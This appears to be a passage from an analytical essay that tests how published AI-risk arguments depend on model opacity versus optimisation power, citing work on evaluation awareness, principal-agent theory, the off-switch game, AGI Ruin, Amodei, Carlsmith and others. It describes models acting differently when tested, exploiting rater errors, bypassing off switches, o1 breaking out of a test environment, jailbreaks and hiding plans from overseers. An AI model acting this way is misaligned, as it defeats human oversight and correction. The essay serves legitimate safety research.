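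In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) looked for the same distinction inside 15 smaller, openly available models. These had between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers used *linear probes*, simple formulas for detecting one pattern in a network's internal activity. They built each probe from the average difference in activity between prompts that suggested a test and prompts that suggested normal use, then tried it on other prompts. The probes separated the two kinds of prompt better in larger models.

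This trend is less secure than the word "predictably" suggests. The researchers left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because its results looked anomalous, and in those models the signal didn't grow with size. For every model, they reported the layer where the probe worked best. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck. They also write that their result lets people forecast deceptive behaviour in future models, but a probe measures what an observer can read from a network, which may differ from what the network uses.

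The finding is also hopeful, because if the signal really is clearer in larger models, inspectors can read it more easily just as tests become less trustworthy. Greater power would then make testing miss problems more often, but make inspection miss this particular problem less often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in at least some layers of all six models it covers.

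Evidence that models act on the distinction is harder to get. Li and colleagues did not study this themselves, but they review work by researchers who did. Several groups altered the internal signals that go with recognising a test and found that the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Anthropic described doing this with its own models in reports from 2025 and 2026. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the signal themselves. However, altering a network's internals can have side effects.

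Developers can also read what a model writes about being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, so the remarks give only a minimum for how often models notice.

Recognising a test can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues mention that a model might behave worse in a test because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Testers would then reject a system that would have behaved well in real use, which wastes a useful system but doesn't let a dangerous one through.

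Together, these studies support the assumption that testing becomes less reliable as systems get stronger, but not the figure of 0.8 or any other particular value, since nobody has measured how often testing misses a harmful objective in a powerful system. Measuring this would require powerful systems whose objectives the researchers already knew.

### Hidden actions and unfinished contracts

Economists have theories of how a *principal*, such as a business owner, controls a hired *agent* who may prefer to do something other than what the principal wants. In some of these theories, control is difficult because of what the principal can't see, and in others because of what the principal can't specify.

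*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) analyses a principal who sees the results of an agent's work but not the effort behind them. Luck also affects the results, so a bad result doesn't prove that the agent was lazy. If the principal doesn't mind risk and the agent does, the ideal arrangement would be a fixed wage in return for the right amount of effort, with the principal bearing all the risk. But a fixed wage gives an unwatched agent no reason to work, so the principal has to tie pay to results, which makes the agent bear some of the risk.

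In Holmström's example, the agent is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks. If the owner can see the effort, then under the best contract the repairman exerts an effort of 1 for a fixed wage of 0.25, and the two parties' joint welfare is 0.75. If the owner sees only how long the machine runs, the repairman exerts an effort of 0.5 under the best contract. His average pay rises to 0.31, and joint welfare falls by a quarter, to 0.56.

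If the owner can observe the repairman's action, a *forcing contract* removes this loss. It guarantees the fixed wage if the repairman makes the agreed effort and penalises him if he doesn't. Holmström also proved that any signal that adds information about the agent's action is worth having, however noisy, if it costs nothing to collect and use. This is encouraging for people who can understand only part of an AI system.

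His method saves money on monitoring by having the principal investigate only after a sufficiently bad result, since the prospect of an investigation still gives the agent a reason to behave. This is less suitable for catastrophic risks. The owner of a broken machine can buy another one, but an investigation after a catastrophe may come too late for anyone to benefit.

Holmström's theory assumes that the principal's only problem is being unable to see what the agent does. The principal already knows what effort is best and can write it into the contract. In the four-system model, this means assuming that inspectors recognise every harmful plan they can see, so full observation reduces $i$ to zero.

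In some cases, the principal loses nothing when the agent's actions are hidden. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring an agent who is neutral about risk. The principal can in effect sell the project to such an agent for a fixed sum. The agent then keeps everything the project earns, so it has every reason to make the best choices whether or not anyone is watching.

An AI that maximises its expected reward is neutral about risk in that reward, so one might hope to control it without understanding it by "selling it the firm", which means letting it bear all the gains and losses from its actions. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain that this would require giving the AI the true human utility function, which covers everything people care about. The designer can therefore ignore the AI's opacity only if its objective is exactly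 right.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers should not expect to manage this, for the same reasons that people rarely write complete contracts. Nobody can think of every situation, working through the ones they think of takes time, and some things are hard to describe unambiguously. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

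Their AI example is a robot that earns reward for moving boxes across a room. It learns a route while the room is empty, and later somebody puts a vase in the way. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because law, reputation and shame add unwritten terms to the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will also need a way to consult such outside norms.

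Watching the robot doesn't add what its objective leaves out. Someone who read all of the reward function before the vase arrived would find no mistake about vases, because it doesn't mention them. Someone watching the robot approach the vase could stop it if they knew the vase was valuable and had time to act. In Holmström's theory, observation lets the principal enforce a standard that both sides already know, whereas here it gives people a chance to notice a standard they forgot to set.

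Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not prove that objectives would stay incomplete under perfect observation. Some of the causes of incompleteness they describe would disappear, such as courts' inability to verify certain terms. But people would still fail to imagine some situations, and thinking would still take effort. These two limits matter more as the optimiser gets stronger.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a similar shift in his own work, from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to models in which employees have several tasks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a well-known result from his later work with Paul Milgrom. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can therefore be better, even though the school could easily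 reward the scores.

The remedy is to weaken the incentive on the measurable task. This resembles the proposals to limit optimisation discussed with quantilizers and proxy objectives, and it doesn't require anyone to observe more. But the problem is partly opacity, since a school that could measure creative teaching could pay for it. The vase is a purer case of an unfinished objective, because the designers had not thought to measure it.

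More observation can also have a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which an informed principal is more likely to overrule the agent. The agent then has less reason to learn about the task, so the principal may do better by staying uninformed. This problem matters less for an AI system whose developers can train it to gather information whether or not people will overrule it.

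### When a helpful system bypasses its off switch

Both kinds of economic theory involve a conflict between what the agent pursues and what the principal wants, but private information can cause problems even when the two don't conflict.

The starting point is *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a robot is unsure how much a human would value some action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. As an invented example, suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the human, who knows which it is. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 0.5 on average, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. A robot that wants what the human wants therefore has a reason to leave the off switch working.

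This result assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) drops that assumption but keeps the others that favour the human. The AI and the human still want exactly the same thing, the human is perfectly rational, and asking for permission carries no penalty.

In their main example, an AI assistant helps a person delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

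| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always asks first. A person with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so they refuse and get 0. A person with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages +2, so they agree. Since each version is equally likely, the average payoff is 1.

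They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that a request means modern code, and refuses it on version 1.0 but allows it on version 2.0. The four combinations yield +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other policy does as well, so a perfectly helpful assistant bypasses the off switch half the time.

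If the person could also see the code type, they would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant would lose nothing by always asking. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, there is always a best policy in which the AI defers. The same holds when the AI can report everything it has observed. Opacity about the AI's *evidence* is therefore enough to create a reason for avoiding shutdown.

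Bypassing the off switch does no harm in this game, because it raises the payoff for both the person and the assistant. It becomes dangerous when people don't know whether an AI shares their aims. A person who saw an AI skip the request for permission could not tell from that alone whether it was helping or had an objective of its own. An off switch is most valuable when people are unsure of a system's aims, but by this argument even a well-meaning system has a reason to bypass it.

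Power probably makes the problem worse. As Garber and colleagues note, a powerful AI may observe more than people do because it has more sensors and computes faster. More of what it knows is then private, unless people find ways to share it. Greater power can therefore produce greater opacity in another way, even if people can inspect every number in the system.

Sharing *some* of the information with the person can make the assistant defer to them less, even as it leaves them better off. In a variant of the file game, the operating system has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the person can see only the first digit, the best policy is for the assistant to ask every time, and the average payoff is 1. If the person can see the full version number, the average payoff rises to about 1.33, but the best policy is now for the assistant to run one type of code without asking.

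This happens because the extra knowledge gives the pair a new way to avoid the worst outcome, which in this case requires the assistant to act alone on one type of code. Garber and colleagues construct other games in which giving the assistant one more possible message to send takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Developers would count this as a step backwards if they measured safety by how often a system asks permission, but as progress if they measured it by results.

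## Which premise carries the weight in published risk arguments

Few writers on AI risk state how much of the danger they attribute to opacity and how much to optimisation power. The removal test gives a rough answer by deleting one of the two from an argument and checking whether the conclusion still holds, weakens or fails. The AI Impacts argument about powerful black boxes no longer shows that AI is riskier than other technology if opacity is removed, and it no longer includes a catastrophe if power is removed. Longer arguments are harder to sort because most offer several reasons for the same conclusion, only some of which involve opacity.

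### Sorting *AGI Ruin*

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky concludes that nobody is on course to build a powerful AI that leaves any survivors. He would accept an AI that does something pivotal with less than an even chance of killing over a billion people, but he gives more than 30 reasons for thinking that developers will miss even this low standard. Transparency would affect some of these reasons far more than others.

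Items 18 to 20 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" are about what an AI can learn from rewards and human feedback. In item 18, he argues that no reward signal reliably shows whether an action was good, because an AI can also earn a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who assign it. In item 19, he adds that no test of a webcam's image can guarantee that everyone off camera is safe. According to item 20, people who rate an AI's answers make regular, predictable mistakes. The best theory of their ratings therefore includes the mistakes, and an AI that maximises ratings will look for cases where the raters err in its favour.

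Yudkowsky calls the problems in items 19 and 20 facts about "the territory, not the map", meaning that they come from the environment, not from anyone's ignorance of the AI. Item 18 makes the same kind of claim without using the phrase. All three problems would remain if the AI were not opaque, as the example of the agent with the camera and the magic box showed.

Interpretability would weaken the arguments in items 18 to 20, though. Item 19 also includes the claim that nobody knows how to make a trained system's goals refer to things in the world instead of to its sense data. Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search would use interpretability to fill this gap in technique. A system that predicts its raters' mistakes must also represent them somehow, and anyone who could find that representation would learn where the ratings go wrong. The facts in items 18 to 20 would still hold, but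 people would no longer have to rely on the reward signal alone.

Items 16, 17 and 25 concern what training produces. In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that training a system on an exact objective doesn't create a system that pursues that objective. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he cites human evolution as evidence. Being able to read the finished system would let developers see that training had failed, but it wouldn't make training work any better.

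According to item 17, developers have no general method for putting a particular property inside a system or for verifying that it is there. Transparency would solve only the second problem. The claim in item 25, that nobody can look at the numbers in a network and tell whether it was planning to kill people, is purely about opacity, so transparency would solve that problem completely.

In item 26 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky supposes that people can see what is happening inside an AI. He argues that if they learned a medium-strength AI was planning to kill them, they still wouldn't know how to build a strong one that wasn't. The developer might refuse to run the system, but a less careful developer would destroy the world two years later. Since Yudkowsky already assumes that people can understand the medium-strength system, removing the premise of opacity doesn't weaken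 this argument.

Knowing which systems are bad may be more useful than Yudkowsky allows. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, auditing gives developers a "mulligan", or a second attempt without penalty. How much this helps depends on how rare good networks are. Suppose (the figures are invented) that inspection catches 90% of bad networks and never rejects a good one. If half of trained networks are good, about 9% of those that pass inspection are bad. If only one in 1,000 is good, about 99% of those that pass are bad. Perfect inspection would let no bad network through, but developers would still have to train about 1,000 networks to find a good one, which is hardly practical for the largest models. The strength of item 26 therefore depends on Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that present methods almost never produce a good network.

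He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from 100 years in the future, so he doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble in principle. He compares the missing ideas to a change in the formula that determines how an artificial neuron responds to its input. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, a complicated curve that worked badly in networks with many layers. Researchers then found that $\max(x,0)$ works much better.

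This is a broader kind of ignorance than opacity. Someone could have a complete account of a sigmoid network without having thought of $\max(x,0)$, though the account might well have helped. Likewise, a complete account of today's most advanced network would not be the textbook. *AGI Ruin* would have no argument left if we removed all the ignorance it assumes, including ignorance of how to design a safe system, but it would lose much less if we removed only the opacity of particular networks.

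The argument fails without the premise that the system has great optimisation power. In item 3, Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the lethality to having to succeed on the first critical try, because people can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. They could survive a mistake with a weak system and learn from it. In item 5, he grants that anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous could use a sponge. He objects to relying on weak systems because they wouldn't stop somebody else from building a strong one.

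The test requires deleting two premises together when they may back each other up, as opacity and the feedback problem may. If developers could read their systems and also had a reliable measure of whether an outcome was good, most of items 16 to 25 would lose their force. The case would then depend mainly on plans too complicated for people to judge (items 28 to 30) and on competition between developers. If only one of the two premises is deleted, the other still provides a reason to expect disaster, so neither is strictly necessary.

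### "Grown, not crafted"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online supplement describes understanding an AI's thoughts as enormously helpful but "not a full solution", because being able to read the thoughts doesn't automatically let anyone rearrange them. This qualifies the book's emphasis on AIs being "grown, not crafted", which sounds like an argument from opacity.

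The slogan combines the claim that developers don't know what they have grown with the claim that they didn't choose it. Only the first claim is about opacity, so the argument is weaker without it but doesn't fail.

One of the supplement's examples, in which reading a network let researchers change it, suggests that the two ideas are closely connected. The independent lab Transluce investigated why a small language model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found strong activity in parts of the network associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. Among dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

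Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but said the fix would have been trivial in a five-line program. It was also a favourable case, because everybody knew the right answer and could check it at once. Someone who wants to correct an AI's goals may not know the right answer or be able to check it. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be. They still support the field, and say that a decade earlier they urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it.

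Optimisation power has a clearer role in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, which describes a hacking test that OpenAI gave its model o1 in 2024. One of the servers that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. MIRI remarks that a less capable model might have stopped there. Instead, o1 found a flaw in the software running the test and got into the program that hosted everything. It then wrote start-up instructions that delivered the secret file directly. Without knowing anything about o1's internals, we can explain this as o1 searching for a way to get the file and finding one that the testers hadn't thought of.

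### Plans chosen at random

Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, published a shorter list of ten concerns in 2023 because he thought *AGI Ruin* emphasised open technical problems over the basics. His three core claims are that AI with strong scientific ability will probably far outperform people, that nobody is on track to know how to aim it, and that an AI with unintended goals will tend to want control of resources. None of these claims is about opacity, which appears near the end of his list.

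Bensinger's main thought experiment locates the danger in plans, whoever or whatever produces them. In it, a plan is picked at random from all those that would achieve some extremely difficult goal, such as inventing fast software that emulates a whole human brain. Bensinger expects that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because a plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats, and people are both a resource and a threat.

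A reader objected that a hunter-gatherer might reason the same way about airlines and conclude that anything needing so many resources and so much coordination must involve enslaving or killing many people. The comparison is partly fair, but people designed airlines, whereas Bensinger's claim is about plans that nobody with human values selected.

Opacity is an unnamed premise of the thought experiment, in which *all we know* about the plan is that it would succeed. If people could read the plan and understand its effects, they could reject it and draw another. Removing opacity therefore weakens the argument only to the extent that people can judge such plans, and they may not be able to judge the most ambitious ones well. Without optimisation power, the argument fails, because a random plan for booking a restaurant table is unlikely to involve seizing the world's resources.

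### What Amodei attributes to opacity

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives opacity a much larger role in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argues that many worries about generative AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity", and that these problems would be far easier to deal with if developers could interpret their models. His claim about the cause and his claim about the remedy don't apply equally well to all his examples.

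Dario Amodei's "The Urgency of Interpretability" attributes many AI risks to opacity, a claim that fits deception best. He argues that the way developers train AI could give a system the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power, and that asking a system about its intentions is like asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. The inclination would come from training, and opacity would explain why nobody caught it.

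In misuse, the harmful objective comes from the user, who might ask for help making a biological weapon. Opacity matters because developers don't know all the dangerous information their model contains, and can discover *jailbreaks*, tricks that get it to ignore its restrictions, only by trying them. Amodei hopes that tools for seeing inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. That would keep a company's customers from bypassing the restrictions, but it wouldn't stop a malicious operator, who could use the same tools to remove them.

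He also mentions that companies can't use AI for some mortgage decisions because the law requires an explanation. This is a real consequence of opacity, but it is an inconvenience rather than a catastrophe.

So his claim is strongest where the problem is detection. His diagnosis depends on opacity, but some of the risks he describes would remain without it. For example, developers could still run a transparent system that had a poor objective.

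The urgency in Dario Amodei's essay "The Urgency of Interpretability" depends on the premise that AI will soon be very powerful. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. At the time, he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, while he expected interpretability to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for it to detect most problems by 2027. Its researchers had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but he believed even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case they had found 3% at best.

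Amodei writes that because nobody can "catch the models red-handed", evidence of the danger stays theoretical, and some people find it compelling while others find it laughable. In item 26, Yudkowsky assumes that proof of a murderous plan would stop only the developer who found it. If Amodei is right, such proof might also persuade governments and competitors. This disagreement is about politics, so research on neural networks will not resolve it.

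Amodei's support for slowing AI development in his later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), doesn't show whether he thinks power is dangerous in itself or mainly because understanding lags behind it. According to the news agency ANI, the essay proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. The evaluators would make the companies less opaque to everyone else. A slower pace would hold back power, but it could also give understanding time to catch up. In 2025, he had already suggested that democracies could use export controls on chips to gain a lead of a year or two, then spend part of it on interpretability.

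### An argument that mentions opacity only in its support

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In outline, they are as follows:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see the use of having power over it.
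2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage.
5. This will grow until people have permanently lost control.
6. Losing control will be an existential catastrophe.

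Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these probabilities. The first premise includes optimisation power, and every later premise depends on the first, so the argument fails without optimisation power.

Opacity does not appear in any of the six premises. In support of the third, Carlsmith lists barriers to understanding among the things that could make the problem unusually hard. Opacity also affects the fourth premise, because developers who recognised a power-seeking system might not deploy it, and the fifth, because people might correct a problem sooner if they understood it.

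Because Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises, halving the probability of the third premise alone through transparency would halve the total, whatever his other figures are. If transparency halved the third, fourth and fifth, the total would fall to an eighth of its original value. Opacity could therefore account for most of the estimated risk, even though it is absent from the argument's outline and removing it would leave the argument's form unchanged.

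### Transparent to the training algorithm

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the premise that neural networks are black boxes in the sense that matters. In their essay *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), they argue that AIs are white boxes because developers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a human brain. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

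Pope and Belrose's argument relies on *gradient descent*, the standard training method, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's score and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their claim that gradient descent would detect a secret plan to kill people and make it less likely, because the circuitry for plotting could instead do something that improves performance.

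Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, replied that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. Pope answered that Soares had missed the point, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He wrote that optimising a system with access to its internals controls it better than optimising it from outside, even if the person optimising it has no idea how it works.

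Belrose and Pope accept that networks are opaque to people but deny that people must understand a network to control it. If they are right, removing the premise of opacity would barely weaken any of these arguments.

Another critic compared having full access to the weights to walking past a dumpster that contains a suitcase of money. The money would be easy to take, but the passer-by doesn't know it is there. The comparison applies to someone who plans to edit the weights by hand, but it applies less well to gradient descent, which finds useful changes without anybody knowing where to look.

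A better objection is that gradient descent responds only to what affects the score. A plan that doesn't change behaviour during training carries no penalty apart from the circuitry it takes up, and a learned optimiser that behaves well to avoid being changed would score well. Whether training reliably reuses spare circuitry is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of AI. Byrnes notes that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without their brain overwriting it. He suspects this is because brains edit desires by a cruder rule than gradient descent, so the example raises concern mainly about AI that learns as a brain does. Belrose thinks the argument holds wherever developers use this kind of optimisation to align a system, not only for language models.

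Much of the disagreement is about whether alignment or capability will come first. Pope argues that human values are easy for a network to learn and act on, so developers will get an aligned AI before they get one capable of destroying civilisation. Soares expects that by studying the insides of networks, people will learn how to make AI much more capable before they learn how to align it.

If Soares is right, the removal test is a misleading guide to policy. The test removes opacity from an argument while holding optimisation power fixed, but actual research that reduced opacity would also increase that power. He also doubts that people's first theory of how an AI thinks will hold once the AI is superintelligent, since even Newton's mechanics failed at high energies after passing every earlier test.

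Byrnes would be pessimistic even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, because some people wouldn't use it. Someone who badly wants an outcome may decide the best way to get it is to build an AI that is just as strongly motivated to achieve it. Others will trust safeguards that don't work, or release an AI just to see what it does. He expects such an AI to escape human control if it is capable enough and more strongly motivated to pursue its goal than to obey.

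This argument would hold even if AI were transparent and easy to align, but it requires that AI be powerful and that well-behaved AIs be unable to contain the others. Belrose expects that they can contain them, because decent people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for millennia.

### Doubts about reading the mechanism

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticise Amodei's remedy on different grounds in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Mechanistic interpretability tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons and the connections between them. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that complexity makes AI models both more powerful and more opaque, and that people may never be able to explain a large model this way.

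One of their reasons is that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind fits in about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. Any short explanation must leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

They also review the discouraging record of attempts to explain how neural networks work. Researchers use *saliency maps* to highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when layers of the network were set to random values. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how a large language model did one task, but their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to *sparse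 autoencoders*, a method for separating a network's activity into recognisable concepts, after a simple baseline did better at detecting harmful requests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". That seems too harsh, since some of the auditors who found the objective Anthropic had hidden in a model made good use of interpretability tools. Their argument about size also shows only that no short explanation can cover everything a model does, and a reviewer who wants to know whether a model is lying doesn't need an explanation that complete.

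They write that safety can progress without mechanistic understanding. They still favor studying what happens inside a model, but prefer to start from patterns of activity spread across many neurons, which researchers have used to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge.

"Opacity" may be too broad a premise for the removal test to delete all at once. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, people could learn enough about a model's honesty to control it while remaining ignorant of its mechanism. An argument that needs only ignorance of the mechanism would then be a much weaker warning. Amodei's claim may hold up better against this criticism than his preferred research does, because a brain scan, his own analogy, doesn't trace thoughts neuron by neuron.

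### Useful understanding and secure understanding

Ben Pace doubted that a partial increase in transparency makes a powerful AI any safer. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), he argued against a view put forward by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah had argued that people make things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work, so understanding AI better is worthwhile even if it brings powerful systems sooner.

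Pace compares an AI to a prison whose inmates do maintenance work. If guards start watching office block 17, they can reward good work and punish bad work there, so they get more useful labour. But prisoners who were digging a tunnel in block 17 will dig in block 18 instead, so the prison is no more secure, even though it is more transparent and better maintained.

How much transparency helps depends on optimisation. Suppose prisoners dig a tunnel from one of 20 blocks, and the guards watch 19 of them. If the tunnel's location is random, the guards find it 95% of the time. If the prisoners know which block is unwatched, the guards never find it, and watching the last block raises their success rate from 0% to 100%. Against a strong adversary, most of the benefit of transparency may come from removing the last blind spots.

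The prisoners need to know where the guards are looking, so guards who changed blocks unpredictably would do much better. An AI might not know what its developers' tools can detect. But as Shah pointed out in his summary of Pace's argument, developers who use those tools during training will select for whatever they miss, even if the AI knows nothing about the tools.

Shah accepted that a powerful adversary makes security necessary, but argued that people shouldn't build one. He would rather make AI systems that try to do what people want, and failing that, keep them weak or not build them. Detecting trouble early would still require a very low failure rate, but it wouldn't require outwitting anything. Bensinger replied that MIRI also wants to avoid creating adversaries, and thinks that most of the difficulty is in doing so. He argued that a powerful search through strange possibilities will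 find loopholes even if nothing in it is hostile.

Pace's argument still holds if the system becomes less opaque, but fails if it becomes fully transparent, because overseers could then see mistakes wherever the system moved them. It also fails without optimisation power, because a system that isn't searching for a way round its overseers won't move its mistakes out of their sight. Of all these arguments, his depends most clearly on opacity and optimisation power together.

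### The results compared

Almost every argument in the table below fails without the premise of optimisation power. This is partly because the arguments conclude that there will be a catastrophe, and only something powerful can cause one. The last column would therefore look much the same for arguments about other kinds of catastrophe. The opacity column is more informative because it varies. The table omits Belrose and Pope, and Hendrycks and Hiscott, because they dispute a premise or a remedy instead of arguing for a danger.

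| Argument | Role of opacity | Role of power | Without opacity | Without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, powerful black boxes | Makes undesired consequences more likely | Makes them catastrophic | Weakens: AI no longer looks unusually risky | Fails |
| *AGI Ruin*, items 18–20 | Leaves developers reliant on the reward signal | Finds harmful ways to score well | Survives, slightly weaker | Fails |
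| *AGI Ruin*, items 16 and 17 | Hides that training went wrong | Makes the mistake fatal | Weakens: lack of control remains | Fails |
| *AGI Ruin*, item 25 | Is the whole complaint | Makes the complaint matter | Fails | Survives, but without a catastrophe |
| *AGI Ruin*, item 26 | None | Makes the next developer's system lethal | Survives | Fails |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Hides what developers have grown | Lets the AI defeat people | Weakens | Fails |
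| Bensinger's list | Leaves the plan unread | Reaches goals that need extreme plans | Weakens | Fails |
| Amodei | Prevents detection and prediction | Makes the problem urgent | Fails as a diagnosis, though some risks remain | Urgency fails, lesser costs remain |
| Carlsmith's six premises | Supports the third premise, and affects the fourth and fifth | Defines the systems in the first premise | Weakens, perhaps greatly | Fails |
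| Soares | Hides how to align the AI | Takes the AI beyond tested theories | Weakens | Fails |
| Byrnes, if control is easy | None | Lets a badly aimed AI escape control | Survives | Fails |
| Pace | Gives an adversary somewhere to hide | Supplies the adversary | Survives partial removal, fails under complete removal | Fails |
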